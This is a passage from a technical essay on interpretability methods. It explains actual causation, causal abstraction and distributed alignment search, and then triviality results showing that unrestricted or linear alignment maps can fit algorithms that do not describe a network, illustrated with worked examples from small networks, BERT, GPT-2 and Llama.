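3. No smaller part of X meets these conditions. (X may consist of several variables.)

Suppose the output is 1 if either a main head or its backup is on, and the backup switches on only if the main head is off. When the main head is on, switching it off turns on the backup, so the output stays at 1. But if the backup is held off, as it was in the original run, switching off the main head changes the output to 0. The main head was therefore an actual cause of the original output.

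Suppose both inputs to an OR gate, A and B, are on. Switching off A while holding B at its actual value of 1 doesn't change the output, but switching off both does, so A and B together are the cause and each is only part of it. Halpern accepts this result, noting that what people ordinarily call causes are often parts of causes under this definition. The original definition also allows some variables to take values they did not actually have, so A counts as a cause in its own right because switching it off changes the output when B is off.

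McGrath and colleagues asked which is responsible for an output, the layer that normally produces it or the parts that compensate when that layer is ablated, and suggested using actual causation to answer this. Under Halpern's definition, the layer is a cause of the output in the intact run, and the compensating parts are causes in the ablated run.

Gong and colleagues carried out the test that the definition describes. They removed the name movers and held the backups at the outputs they had in the intact model. The score fell by a further 0.57, from 2.29 to about 1.72. Other parts could still respond to the removal. For example, Vaidyanathan and colleagues report that one of the negative name movers switches from hurting performance to helping it when the name movers are gone.

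The definition still leaves open which alternative values to consider. If the backup could take any value and the output were the sum of the two heads, setting the backup to −1 would reduce the output from 1 to 0, so the backup being off would count as a cause. Halpern (2008), in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, argues that structural equations alone cannot determine what caused what, and adds a theory of what is normal. For a network, a natural standard of normality is the set of activations that occur on ordinary inputs.

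### What a claim of necessity must hold fixed

Whether the name movers are necessary depends on what happens to the rest of the model when they are removed. In Gong and colleagues' data, removing them lowers the score by 0.28 points when later heads are free to respond, and by about 0.85 when the eight backups are frozen. A complete claim of necessity therefore has to specify the ablation, the inputs and any other parts that the researcher has already removed.

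The effect of removing some heads can even change sign depending on which others have already been removed. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that removing all the heads outside GPT-2 small's indirect-object circuit lowers the score by 1.44 when the model is otherwise intact, but raises it by 1.08 when the circuit's own heads are already gone. Removing all 144 heads therefore leaves a higher score than removing only the 26 in the circuit.

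Whether to let later parts respond when a head is removed depends on the purpose. An engineer who wants to delete the head should let them respond, to see what the model will do afterwards. A researcher who wants to explain the original answer should hold possible backups at their original values while removing the head. Mueller recommends also activating parts that are normally inactive, because this can reveal redundant parts that single ablations miss. Searching every combination of parts would be more reliable, but it is impractical for large models.

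Claims of sufficiency depend on background conditions too. Heimersheim and Nanda use the prompts "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of" as an example. Patching between them can find parts that distinguish the two politicians, but not parts that register the need for a country, since those parts work the same way on both prompts. If patching one head changes the answer from "America" to "Germany", the head is sufficient only when the rest of the model is already set up to name a country.

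## When a network implements an algorithm

Ablation and patching can show that a part matters to a behaviour, but researchers usually also want to say what the parts do together. For instance, Wang and colleagues' account of how GPT-2 small identifies indirect objects is in effect a claim that the network implements an algorithm. Such a claim has to specify what certain activations represent and how the network combines them. Causal abstraction is a theory of when such claims are true. It treats the network and the algorithm as two causal models, and its criterion is whether corresponding interventions on them have corresponding effects.

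### Two models and two maps

The definition has four ingredients:

1. a detailed model L, here the network, with a variable for every unit
2. a simple model H, the proposed algorithm
3. a map τ from states of the network to states of the algorithm
4. a map ω from interventions on the network to interventions on the algorithm

Write Run(L, i) for the state that L ends up in after the intervention i. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if, for every intervention that ω covers,

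τ(Run(L, i)) = Run(H, ω(i))

If we intervene on the network, run it and translate the result (left), we must get the same result as when we translate the intervention first and then run the algorithm (right). Choosing an input also counts as an intervention, so the algorithm must match the network in ordinary runs too. Geiger, Harding and Icard call this relation an exact transformation.

For the small network that computes |x1 − x2|, the algorithm could have one intermediate variable, d = |x1 − x2|, and the output y = d. The state map is d = h1 + h2. Patching both hidden units from the run on input (3, 1) into the run on (1, 4) gives hidden values of (2, 0) and an output of 2. The matching intervention on the algorithm sets d to 2, which also gives an output of 2. No intervention on d corresponds to the earlier patch of h1 alone, which gave 5, because that patch changes only one of the two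 units that together encode d. That result therefore isn't evidence against the algorithm.

This is a *constructive* abstraction. Each variable of the algorithm has its own non-overlapping group of network units, and a separate map for each group translates the group's values into the variable's values. Some units may belong to no group. The intervention map then covers only interventions on whole groups.

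### The equality network

Geiger, Harding and Icard's main example is a task that psychologists have given to children and chimpanzees. The subject sees two pairs of objects. The objects within each pair are either the same or different, and the subject has to say whether this relation is the same for both pairs. For example, (A, A, B, B) and (A, B, C, D) both get the answer "same", and (A, B, C, C) gets "different".

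The obvious algorithm has three steps. It sets a variable B1 to 1 if the first two objects match and 0 if they don't, sets B2 in the same way for the last two, and outputs C = 1 ("same") if B1 equals B2.

The hand-built network takes four inputs, each 0 or 1, and has two hidden layers of four units and one output. Its weights form three matrices, one for each layer after the inputs. Written out as equations, the first hidden layer is two copies of the small network's hidden layer:

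h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2)
h2 = ReLU(x2 − x1)
h3 = ReLU(x3 − x4)
h4 = ReLU(x4 − x3)

The second hidden layer and the output are:

k1 = ReLU(h1 + h2 − h3 − h4)
k2 = ReLU(h3 + h4 − h1 − h2)
k3 = ReLU(h1 + h2)
k4 = ReLU(h3 + h4)
y = ReLU(k1 + k2 − 0.99k3 − 0.99k4)

An output of 0 means "same" and a positive output means "different". On 0/1 inputs, h1 + h2 is 1 if the inputs in the first pair differ and 0 if they match, and h3 + h4 does the same for the second pair. If the inputs differ in exactly one pair, the output is 1 − 0.99 = 0.01. If they differ in both pairs, the last ReLU turns −1.98 into 0, and if they differ in neither, the output is 0.

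Geiger, Harding and Icard's matrix for the output layer shows the last two weights as +0.99, but the example works only with minus signs. With +0.99, the input (1, 0, 1, 0) would give 1.98, which means "different", but the correct answer is "same" because both pairs differ. Geiger and colleagues' *Causal Abstraction* includes the minus signs in its formula for a larger version of the network.

The proposed alignment assigns h1 and h2 to B1, h3 and h4 to B2, and y to C. It sets B1 to 1 when h1 = h2, and B2 to 1 when h3 = h4. We can test the alignment by patching the values of h1 and h2 from a run on the source input (1, 0, 0, 0) into a run on the base input (0, 0, 0, 1).

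| Run | h1, h2 | h3, h4 | Network output | B1 | B2 | Algorithm's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base (0, 0, 0, 1) | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 0.01 (different) | 1 | 0 | different |
| Source (1, 0, 0, 0) | 1, 0 | 0, 0 | 0.01 (different) | 0 | 1 | different |
| Base with h1, h2 from the source | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0 (same) | 0 | 0 | same |

The network and the algorithm agree. The test is demanding because both unpatched runs give "different" and the patched run gives "same", so the patch cannot have worked by carrying over the source's answer.

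With 16 possible inputs, there are 16 × 16 = 256 such experiments for each of B1 and B2. All of them succeed, because later layers depend only on the sum h1 + h2, which is 0 when a pair matches and 1 when it doesn't.

The map for B1 has to leave out the state where h1 and h2 are both 1. No 0/1 input produces this state, but an experimenter could set it. Since h1 and h2 are equal, the map would translate it as "the first pair match". If the second pair also match, the algorithm's answer is then "same", but the network outputs 2 − 1.98 = 0.02, or "different". Geiger, Harding and Icard therefore allow maps that are undefined for some states, and constructive abstraction covers only interventions whose values the network can reach from real inputs. An algorithm can thus be a perfect abstraction of a network and still fail to predict what the network does in states that no input produces.

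*Causal Abstraction* shows that every alignment of this kind breaks down into three operations. In this example, we first drop the units k1 to k4, connecting the first hidden layer directly to the output. We then merge h1 and h2 into one variable, and h3 and h4 into another. Finally, we merge values, so that (1, 0) and (0, 1) both become "different".

### Right answers from the wrong algorithm

Merging values can go too far. The network from the first section that outputs the larger of two positive numbers computes (h1 + h2 + h3)/2, where h3 = x1 + x2. A natural description is that h1 and h2 act as a switch indicating which input is larger, and that the network then outputs that input. This description gives the correct output for every pair of positive inputs.

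But it fails under patching. If we copy h1 and h2 from the run on (3, 1) into the run on (1, 4), the switch now indicates that the first input is larger, so the algorithm outputs 1. The network outputs (2 + 0 + 5)/2 = 3.5. A better algorithm adds the size of the difference to the sum and halves the result, which under the same patch also gives (2 + 5)/2 = 3.5. Geiger and colleagues present the switch as a constructive abstraction of this network, but by their own definition it isn't one, because the network's output depends on the size of the difference as well as its direction.

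Trained networks rarely match an algorithm perfectly, so researchers use a graded measure called interchange-intervention accuracy, the share of patching experiments in which the network gives the output the algorithm predicts. If the source and base inputs are always the same, this is ordinary accuracy.

*Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* illustrates the measure with a small network that computes AND correctly on all four input pairs. The algorithm has one intermediate variable for each of the two inputs, and each variable allows 4 × 4 = 16 patching experiments. The network's output differs from the algorithm's in 6 of the 32 experiments, so it scores 26/32, or 81.25%.

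This score is less impressive than it sounds. A patch that did nothing would score 75% on this task, because changing one input to AND often leaves the answer unchanged. On the equality task with 0/1 inputs, changing the result of either test always reverses the answer, so a patch that did nothing would score only 50%. Accuracy is hard to interpret without this baseline. It is also an average, so it can hide consistent failures on a rare kind of input. *Causal Abstraction* mentions an alternative by Beckers and colleagues that uses the largest discrepancy instead.

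### Changing the coordinates

The hand-built network keeps each equality test in its own pair of units. Networks that learn by gradient descent usually spread information over many units, so there may be no grouping of units that matches the algorithm, even if the network computes the right intermediate values.

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, show this with another AND network. Its hidden units rotate the two inputs by 20 degrees:

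h1 = 0.94x1 − 0.34x2
h2 = 0.34x1 + 0.94x2

The output is "true" if h1 + h2 − 1.8 is positive. This value is about 0.08 on (1, 1) and negative on the other three inputs, so the network computes AND correctly.

Suppose h1 stands for the first input and h2 for the second. Patching h1 from (1, 1) into the run on (0, 1) should then give "true", since both inputs to AND would be 1. Instead, the patched hidden values of 0.60 and 0.94 give an output of −0.26, or "false".

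Rotating the hidden values back by 20 degrees gives two new coordinates that equal x1 and x2 exactly. If we replace the first new coordinate with its value from (1, 1), then rotate forward, the hidden values are 0.60 and 1.28 and the output is 0.08, or "true". Of the 32 possible experiments, 30 give results that match the algorithm in the original coordinates, and all 32 do in the new ones.

A one-to-one change of variables like this one is a *translation*. In Geiger, Harding and Icard's *abstraction under translation*, we first translate the variables and then group the new ones. Interventions on the new variables still behave like interventions on separate parts. We can set two of them in either order with the same result, and if we set one twice, only the second value remains.

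### Distributed alignment search

For a 20-degree rotation in two dimensions, we could find the right coordinates by hand. Distributed alignment search finds them in larger networks by training. The researcher proposes an algorithm and chooses a layer and a number of dimensions for each of its variables. Each training step then works as follows:

1. Run the base and source inputs through the network and record their activations at the chosen layer.
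2. Rotate both lists of activations.
3. Replace some of the base's rotated coordinates with the source's.
4. Rotate back, let the network finish its run, and compare its output with the algorithm's prediction.

Gradient descent adjusts the rotation to reduce the disagreement, while the network's own weights stay fixed. In the original method, the researcher finds the number of dimensions by trial and error, but *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) describes a version that learns this number along with the rotation.

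Geiger, Wu and colleagues applied the method to three-layer ReLU networks they had trained on the equality task, with each object represented by a random list of numbers. The networks performed perfectly, even on objects absent from the training data. The researchers tested the two-test algorithm and two alternatives that also solve the task. One alternative computes only the first equality test as an intermediate step. The other stores only the identity of the first object and does all the computation in the last step. The table gives the best accuracy for each, in percent. The last column comes from a brute-force search over groups of whole neurons, without a rotation.

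| Intermediate variables | Rotation, layer 1 | Rotation, layer 2 | Rotation, layer 3 | Groups of neurons, layer 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both equality tests | 100 | 67 | 53 | 60 |
| First equality test only | 99 | 65 | 50 | 64 |
| Identity of the first object | 52 | 55 | 52 | 50 |

The first layer computes both tests, but only the rotation reveals them. Accuracy falls to about the 50% baseline by the third layer, presumably because the network has by then combined the tests into an answer. The identity algorithm's failure shows that the search doesn't succeed with just any algorithm that gives the right outputs. However, the researchers measured these accuracies on the same examples they used to train the rotation, and each is the best of three attempts, so they may be somewhat inflated.

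As a check, the researchers ran the search on networks with random weights, which perform at chance on the task and have no learned algorithm to find. The search could not raise the accuracy in small networks, but it did when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-number input. High accuracy is therefore better evidence that a network implements the algorithm when the hidden layer is small relative to the input.

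Even with a perfect score, it can be unclear what a variable represents. In a second experiment, the language model BERT judged whether one sentence follows from another that differs by a single word. For instance, "A man is talking to someone in a taxi" implies the same sentence with "car", and negating both sentences reverses the implication. The search found a perfect match in the ninth layer for an algorithm with two variables, one for negation and one for whether the first word implies the second.

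The researchers then trained a second rotation to look for smaller parts inside the variable for the two words. The variable separated into the identities of the words with 97% to 98% accuracy, so BERT appeared to be storing both "taxi" and "car" and had not yet reduced them to the fact that one implies the other. The same test on the equality networks reached only 50% to 51% accuracy, so those networks seem to store the relation and not the objects.

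### Months, weekdays and hours

Causal abstraction is most useful when two algorithms give the same answers. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, studied such a case in Llama-3.1-8B, a 2024 language model that is small by current standards. They asked it questions such as "What month is six months after August?" Language models represent the months as points around a circle, so Llama might answer by moving six steps around it. Or it might add 6 and 8 to get 14, then convert 14 to February.

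The algorithms differ in their intermediate values. On a circle of months, 3 and 15 are both March. In ordinary addition, they are different numbers, and the model would convert both to March only at the end.

For additions of up to one full cycle, Llama answered 82% of questions about months correctly, 92% about weekdays and 97% about hours. The researchers used distributed alignment search to locate representations of the starting month, the number of months to add and the resulting month at the last word of the question. For example, patching the representation of the starting month from "six months after October" into "two months after April" should produce "December".

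They could set the starting month and the number to add with more than 95% accuracy just before the multi-layer perceptron in layer 18. Just after it, accuracy for the starting month fell by about 80 percentage points, but they could now set the result. The results were very similar for weekdays, hours and plain sums such as "6+8=", which suggested that all four tasks share one mechanism.

To find out what that mechanism computes, the researchers patched between tasks:

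- **From sums to months.** Moving the result of "6+8=" into a question about months should give "February". For months, this worked about as often as the model answers such questions correctly in the first place. Accuracy was at least 40% for all three kinds of question.
- **From months to sums.** Moving the result of "six months after August" into an addition prompt should give 14. More than 60% of such patches gave the predicted sum, if we include cases where the model output 114 instead of 14. Questions with the same answer but different sums, such as 3 and 15 for March, led to different numbers.

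The second result is hard to explain if Llama works only with positions on a circle of twelve months. It also helps explain some of the model's mistakes. When Llama got a question wrong, patching still produced the right sum in 63% of cases (for "twenty months after October", the right sum is 30). Llama had often added correctly and then failed to convert the sum to a month.

Feucht and colleagues traced the addition to 28 neurons, about 0.2% of those in the layer-18 perceptron. Setting them to zero reduced accuracy on plain sums from 95% to 24%, while setting all the perceptron's other neurons to zero reduced it only to 86%.

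The scores are well below the 100% of the equality networks, but a random month would be right only about 8% of the time, compared with 50% for a random answer to the equality task. The scores are therefore good evidence that Llama computes an ordinary sum, although the match is only approximate. The researchers did not work out how later layers convert the sum into a month, so they explained only one of the algorithm's two steps. They also did not test other models or questions that count backwards.

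### Other methods as special cases

*Causal Abstraction* argues that many interpretability methods test different kinds of abstraction, whether or not researchers think of them this way. Checking only a network's outputs tests a simple model with two variables, an input and an output. Mediation analysis adds a third variable between them. Activation patching, path patching (which follows an effect along particular connections), ablation, circuit analysis, concept erasure and steering also fit the framework, but they use different interventions and simple models. The framework makes these methods easier to compare because it requires every study to state the simple model it is testing.

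Methods that learn features, including sparse autoencoders, produce a candidate for the change of coordinates. They fit the definition less well when a network has more features than dimensions, as with the three features in a plane described earlier, because a one-to-one translation is then impossible. *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* (Englberger and Dhami, 2025) proposes a more general definition, based on category theory, that allows for such cases.

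### Implementation as abstraction

Philosophers have long asked what it takes for a physical system, such as a brain, to carry out a computation. An early answer was that the system's states must map onto the computation's states so that the two sequences match. Hilary Putnam and John Searle objected that such mappings are too easy to find. David Chalmers replied that the system's parts must also have the same causal relations as the computation's parts.

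Geiger, Harding and Icard develop this reply. On their account, a system implements a computation if the computation is a constructive abstraction of the system after the system is translated by a map from some admissible class. The account makes claims about implementation testable by patching and explains how an internal state can mean something. In the equality network, h3 and h4 together represent whether the last two inputs match, because they have the same role as B2 in the algorithm.

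The account has more trouble explaining mistakes. Suppose a network follows the equality algorithm except that it treats one pair of different objects as a match. Judged by the equality algorithm, the network misrepresents that pair. But another algorithm, with the exception built into B2, describes the network perfectly, and under that algorithm there is no mistake. Geiger, Harding and Icard acknowledge that we can speak of misrepresentation only if we sometimes prefer a simpler algorithm to a more accurate one.

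Their definition also leaves open which maps are allowed. Most researchers allow only linear ones, such as rotations, partly because later parts of a network can easily use information they can read as a weighted sum. But some small networks store information in ways that no rotation can separate. Geiger, Harding and Icard cite recurrent networks that learned to repeat a sequence of symbols and encoded each symbol's position in the size of its vector, but knew of no comparable case for a causal variable in a large pretrained language model.

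Another of their examples shows a drawback of more permissive maps. A circuit solves the equality task with two intermediate variables, D1 and D2. D1 is 1 if the first pair matches. D2 computes the final answer directly from all four inputs, and the output copies D2. No part of this circuit tests the second pair separately.

We can still define B2 as 1 when D1 equals D2, and 0 otherwise. On (0, 0, 0, 1), D1 is 1 and D2 is 0, so B2 is 0, which is correct because the two values in the second pair differ. Replacing D2 with B2 is a one-to-one translation that turns the circuit into exactly the two-test algorithm.

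However, the interventions become strange. To match an intervention that only sets B1 to 0 in the algorithm, we have to set D1 to 0 in the circuit and also rewire D2 to output 1 whenever the two values in the second pair differ.

*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) identifies which translations avoid this problem. Once we assign a group of coordinates to each variable, we can change the coordinates within a group and rearrange them without breaking any constructive abstraction based on those groups. Any other translation breaks at least one such abstraction, though it may preserve others. In the equality network, for example, we can safely replace h1 and h2 with their sum and difference, but mixing h1 with h3 may not be safe. The translation of the circuit mixes D1 with D2. The theorem applies to groups already identified, so it doesn't rule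 out the rotations that distributed alignment search uses to find them.

Geiger, Harding and Icard accept that the circuit implements the two-test algorithm, at least in a minimal sense. They think it seems not to because we expect certain things of a good explanation, such as predicting what a system will do with new inputs. This position is consistent, but it makes implementation a weak claim unless the researcher also states which maps were allowed. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves that if any map is allowed, then under fairly mild conditions every network that solves a task implements every algorithm for that task.

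## Alignments that pass the test without describing the network

A definition of "implements" is of little use if nearly everything satisfies it. In philosophy, a triviality argument is an argument that a definition has this defect. The best-known examples are Putnam's (1988) and Searle's (1992) objections to early accounts of computation, and researchers have now found similar problems in causal abstraction.

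### Stones and algorithms

If we are free to choose the labels, we can easily match an object's states to a computation's. For example, when a stone cools from 20 degrees to 19 and then to 18, we can label 20 degrees "the input is (0, 0, 0, 1)", 19 degrees "B1 = 1 and B2 = 0", and 18 degrees "the answer is different". The stone then passes through the states of the equality algorithm from the previous section in the right order. With other labels, the same three temperatures could be steps in a chess program.

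Chalmers's reply rules out the stone because it requires each component of the computation's state to correspond to its own part of the physical system, with matching causal relations. The stone has no separate parts for B1 and B2, so we can't set B1 to 0 and leave B2 alone, and there is no fact about what state the stone would then have ended up in.

Causal abstraction makes this reply precise. However, *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* shows that causal abstraction's requirement of matching interventions is too weak if researchers may use any function (called an alignment map) to translate a network's activations into the algorithm's variables.

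### Why an unrestricted map can fit any algorithm

The theorem applies to any algorithm and network that meet five conditions:

1. It is possible to number the inputs 1, 2, 3 and so on, even if the list never ends. This is true of texts and digital images.
2. Two different inputs never produce the same activations at any layer, so the network loses no information about its input.
3. At every layer, each possible answer has some setting of the activations that makes the network give it, without a tie.
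4. The network has enough layers and units to give each of the algorithm's variables its own place, in the right order, with at least one unit to spare in each layer.
5. The network solves the task.

The paper proves that transformers with random starting weights meet the second condition with probability 1, if we ignore rounding, even though ReLU turns all negative numbers into zero. The third condition can fail in language models with very large vocabularies, although this seems rare in practice.

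If all five conditions hold, some one-to-one map makes every patching experiment give the result the algorithm predicts. We can see why by finding such a map for the switch algorithm, which failed earlier as a description of the network that outputs the larger of two positive numbers. That network outputs half the sum of its three hidden units, whereas the algorithm outputs whichever input the switch selects.

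Suppose the only inputs are (3, 1) and (1, 4). We describe the hidden units by three new coordinates, the first of which stands for the switch. We assign the coordinates (1, 1, 1) to the hidden state for (3, 1), and (2, 2, 2) to the one for (1, 4). We can identify the input from any one coordinate, so we can tell from the first coordinate which number is larger.

Patching the first coordinate from the run on (3, 1) into the run on (1, 4) gives (1, 2, 2). Neither ordinary run produces this combination, so we can choose which hidden state it stands for. The algorithm predicts an output of 1, so we pick a hidden state that produces 1.

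| Run | New coordinates | Hidden units | Network output | Algorithm's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | 1, 1, 1 | 2, 0, 4 | 3 | 3 |
| (1, 4) | 2, 2, 2 | 0, 3, 5 | 4 | 4 |
| (1, 4) with the switch from (3, 1) | 1, 2, 2 | 1, 1, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| (3, 1) with the switch from (1, 4) | 2, 1, 1 | 0.5, 0.5, 1 | 1 | 1 |

The algorithm now passes every test only because we looked up its answers and wrote them into the map. The proof does the same for every layer and for an infinite list of inputs. The second condition allows every coordinate to identify the input, and the third guarantees that a suitable hidden state always exists. The choice of hidden state doesn't depend on how the network computes its answer, so any algorithm for the task can pass.

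A linear map does not allow this trick, because in three dimensions, choosing new coordinates for three linearly independent hidden states determines the new coordinates of every other state.

The theorem proves that a suitable map exists, but it doesn't guarantee that training could find one from limited data, or that a map fitted to some inputs would work on others. If we add the input (5, 2) to the example, we have to invent four more entries, and we can't infer them from the table. The paper describes the construction as a form of extreme overfitting.

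### Fitting algorithms to untrained networks

The paper's experiments tested what training can find in practice by running distributed alignment search with three kinds of map. The simplest picked out single units, the next were linear maps equivalent to rotations, as in the original method, and the most powerful were reversible neural networks, which can bend the space of activations as well as rotate it.

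The network trained on the equality task had three hidden layers of 16 units. When the alignments were rotations, accuracy fell in the third layer, as earlier researchers had found, but when they were reversible networks, it was close to perfect in every layer. So the earlier finding about where the network carries out the equality tests depends on allowing only rotations.

The theorem covers only networks that solve the task, but the experiments also tested an untrained network. There, the most powerful map reached over 80% interchange-intervention accuracy with the two-test algorithm, compared with about 50% for guessing.

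For the algorithm that stores only the first object's identity, accuracy stayed near 50% with every kind of map. The obstacle seems to have been the map's size rather than the network. A map trained on 1.28 million patching experiments got no more than 55% of them right, while one trained on only 1,000 got more than 99% of them right, presumably by memorising them.

The network had not discarded the first object's identity either, since no two of 1.28 million inputs produced the same activations. The information that a map would need was there, but only in tiny differences. In the third layer, the activations for the closest pairs of inputs with the same answer were only about 0.0003 apart, compared with 0.09 for pairs with different answers.

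The researchers also tested four language models from the Pythia family, with 31 million to 410 million parameters, on identifying indirect objects. Their algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the giver's name came first or second at the start of the text. In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", John's name came second, so the algorithm answers with the first name, "Mary". Only the two larger models learned the task in training, but a non-linear map reached 100% accuracy on untrained models of all four sizes. An untrained model can't identify indirect objects, so the map itself must have been doing the task.

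The largest model could do the task only after about 3,000 training steps. The most powerful map was almost perfectly accurate throughout training. Smaller non-linear maps reached perfect accuracy only later, and linear maps came close only once the model was fully trained.

These tests used new sentences but familiar names. When the researchers tested the maps on names that were not in the maps' training data, they could no longer find a map that worked for the untrained model. For the trained model, the non-linear map was still perfect and the linear one still did reasonably well. This is the most useful result because it separates a model that can do the task from one that can't, but it comes from a single model and one way of making the test harder.

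The paper's title refers to the choice these results force on researchers. If they allow only linear maps, they may miss information that the network stores in some other way, but if they allow any map, they can confirm almost any hypothesis about the network. Researchers who used probes argued over the same tradeoff when deciding how powerful a probe should be, and they never settled it.

### Implementing without explaining

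Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem's conclusion, just as they accept that the circuit with D1 and D2 implements the two-test algorithm in a minimal sense. On their interventionist view, control is what matters, and a researcher can use the map to set each of the algorithm's variables inside the network, one at a time, and predict the resulting output. They compare the theorem to results that people often treat as good news, such as the claim that any good regulator of a system must contain a model of it.

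Such a claim may not help us predict new behaviour, as a good explanation is expected to. Suppose a child solves the equality task with pairs of shapes and pairs of faces. If the child uses the two-test algorithm, we can expect success with pairs of arrows too, as long as the child can tell up from down. But the prediction is reliable only if the algorithm's variables correspond to something native to the way the child thinks. If we invented that correspondence, it gives us no reason to expect anything about arrows.

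Accepting this reply means accepting most of the objection. Researchers who report that a model implements an algorithm usually mean to distinguish it from models that solve the same task in other ways, but they can't do so if "implements" has only its minimal sense. A perfect patching score is then a first step, and the real evidence has to come from showing that the algorithm predicts something new.

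The map does give control over the network, but anyone who uses the table above to make the network output 1 must already know that the algorithm's answer is 1. They can use the map to answer what-if questions only because someone has stored the answers in it.

Geiger and colleagues also understate how easy it can be to find such maps. They write that even multi-layered reversible networks could not learn the necessary interventions in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*. That is true of the first-object algorithm, but the same kind of map reached 100% accuracy on untrained language models.

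The test with unfamiliar names gives some support to their emphasis on generalisation. They also cite a 2025 study by Huang and colleagues in which variables located with linear maps helped to predict how well a model would do on altered versions of a task. For instance, a model that can determine whether a price lies between two numbers might get the price in Turkish lira instead of dollars.

### Whether linear maps are a principled choice

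The obvious remedy is to allow only linear maps, since the theorem then no longer applies. Later layers can easily use whatever a linear map can read, which is one reason for this restriction. In the largest Pythia model, the accuracy of linear maps also followed the model's own performance during training, as we would expect if the maps were detecting something the model had learned.

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* tentatively favors this conclusion but offers no formal justification for it. The paper's linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so they may have learned part of the task too. Rotations alone can also fit an algorithm to a random network if its hidden layer is large enough.

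But there is growing evidence that some networks store information non-linearly. Neuroscientists commonly use linear maps to compare brain activity with computational models, and they have a similar dispute. Some consider arbitrary linear maps too permissive, while others think they may be too restrictive. Geiger and colleagues expect the right restriction to vary with the system and the task.

Linearity is therefore best treated as a hypothesis about how a particular network stores information. A search that allows only linear maps assumes this hypothesis, so evidence for it has to come from elsewhere. Even where the hypothesis is true, a linear map can pass the test without describing the network.

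### The subspace illusion

In 2023, Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues described an "interpretability illusion" that can occur when researchers patch a single direction. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) explains the illusion as a combination of two directions. One separates the inputs but has no effect on the output. The other can affect the output but is dormant, meaning inactive on all ordinary inputs.

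Suppose the activations at some layer are two numbers, (a, b). The value of a is 1 when a sentence mentions France and −1 when it mentions Germany, but it has no effect on later layers. The value of b is always 0, although raising it would push the answer towards "Paris". The model normally computes the capital through a path that uses neither number.

A researcher now patches along the diagonal between the two directions, replacing a + b and keeping a − b. For Germany, the activations are (−1, 0), so a + b and a − b are both −1. The patch changes a + b to 1, its value for France, and leaves a − b at −1, so the activations become (0, 1). The dormant number has risen from 0 to 1, and the answer moves towards "Paris".

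Patching a or b alone would have had no effect, because later layers don't use a, and b is 0 in both runs. Yet it looks as though the diagonal stores the country that the model uses to answer.

Makelov and colleagues objected that such a patch relies on the network's null space, the set of changes that later layers ignore. Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied in 2024 that a genuine representation can also lie partly in the null space. (Atticus Geiger co-wrote both papers.) They also argued that the illusions may come from particular ways of evaluating a patch, and that what counts as an illusion depends on the definition of causality.

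The two-unit network for absolute differences supports the reply about the null space. Its output depends on h1 + h2 but not on h1 − h2. Patching h1 from the run on (3, 1) into the run on (2, 2) raises both the sum and the difference from 0 to 2, so half of the change falls in the null space. A rule against using the null space would therefore exclude h1, even though h1 is a real part of the computation.

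The two cases still differ, because h1 + h2 varies across ordinary inputs while b stays constant. Setting b to 1 puts the model in a state that no input produces. Grant and colleagues note that the illusion therefore fits their account of unnatural activations. The change in a is harmless in their sense, but the change in b activates a hidden pathway.

A researcher could therefore catch this illusion by checking whether the patched activations resemble those of ordinary runs, but the same check can miss a more general version of the problem.

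### Parasite features

Sutter and colleagues call a combination of two directions a "parasite feature" when one direction separates the inputs, the other steers the output, and the two have no causal connection in the network. The model may use both directions, but for different purposes.

Their thought experiment starts with a language model that makes verbs agree with their subjects, continuing "The key next to the counter" with "is" and "The keys next to the counter" with "are". We then add a neuron that takes the value −1 for masculine subjects and 1 for feminine ones. The neuron has no outgoing connections, so the model behaves exactly as before. The model clearly doesn't use the subject's gender to choose between "is" and "are".

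A linear map can still make it appear to do so. Let g be the value of the added neuron, and let n be the model's activation along its number direction, which is −1 for singular subjects and 1 for plural ones. Suppose the model writes "are" when n is positive. We can describe the same activations with two new coordinates, p = g and q = n − g. The map from (g, n) to (p, q) is linear and one-to-one, and n = p + q.

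| Run | g | n | p | q | Verb |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The man next to the counter" | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 | is |
| "The woman next to the counter" | 1 | −1 | 1 | −2 | is |
| Man, with p from the woman | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | are |
| Woman, with p from the man | −1 | −3 | −1 | −2 | is |

Both patches match an algorithm that uses "is" for masculine subjects and "are" for feminine ones. The coordinate p is the inert neuron, and changing that neuron alone would do nothing. The effect comes from holding the other coordinate, n − g, constant, which forces n up by 2 when g is raised by 2.

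A rotation can't do this here. Swapping the position along any single direction in this plane raises n by at most 1, from −1 to 0, so n never becomes positive. A general linear map can stretch the space as well as rotate it.

Sutter and colleagues prove that such a map exists under three conditions. First, there must be a steering direction. Pushing the activations along it past a threshold forces one output, and pushing them past the opposite threshold forces the other. Second, a discriminative direction must cleanly separate two classes of input. Third, the classes must be compact enough.

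The third condition arises because the map multiplies the difference between two inputs along the discriminative direction by some factor and adds the result along the steering direction. The factor has to be large enough that a patch between classes crosses the steering threshold, but small enough that a patch within a class does not. If the members of a class are too spread out, no factor meets both requirements. The paper also proves a version for rotations, with stricter conditions.

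The theorem also requires the network to give the algorithm's answers in ordinary runs, a condition the paper doesn't state. In the gender example, patching the sentence about the woman into itself changes nothing, so the model still writes "is" where the algorithm gives "are". The gender rule would therefore fail a test that included such runs. Including them would seldom help researchers, though, because they usually test algorithms that do give the right answers.

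### The carry in two-digit addition

Sutter and colleagues studied such an algorithm in Llama-3.1-8B, which solves more than 99% of two-digit additions. In the proposed algorithm, which comes from a standard benchmark for interpretability methods, the model adds the ones digits, adds the tens digits, and keeps a variable for whether to carry a one. The sum 27 + 64 = 91 requires a carry, but 18 + 11 = 29 does not. Patching the carry variable from the second sum into the first should change the first answer from 91 to 81.

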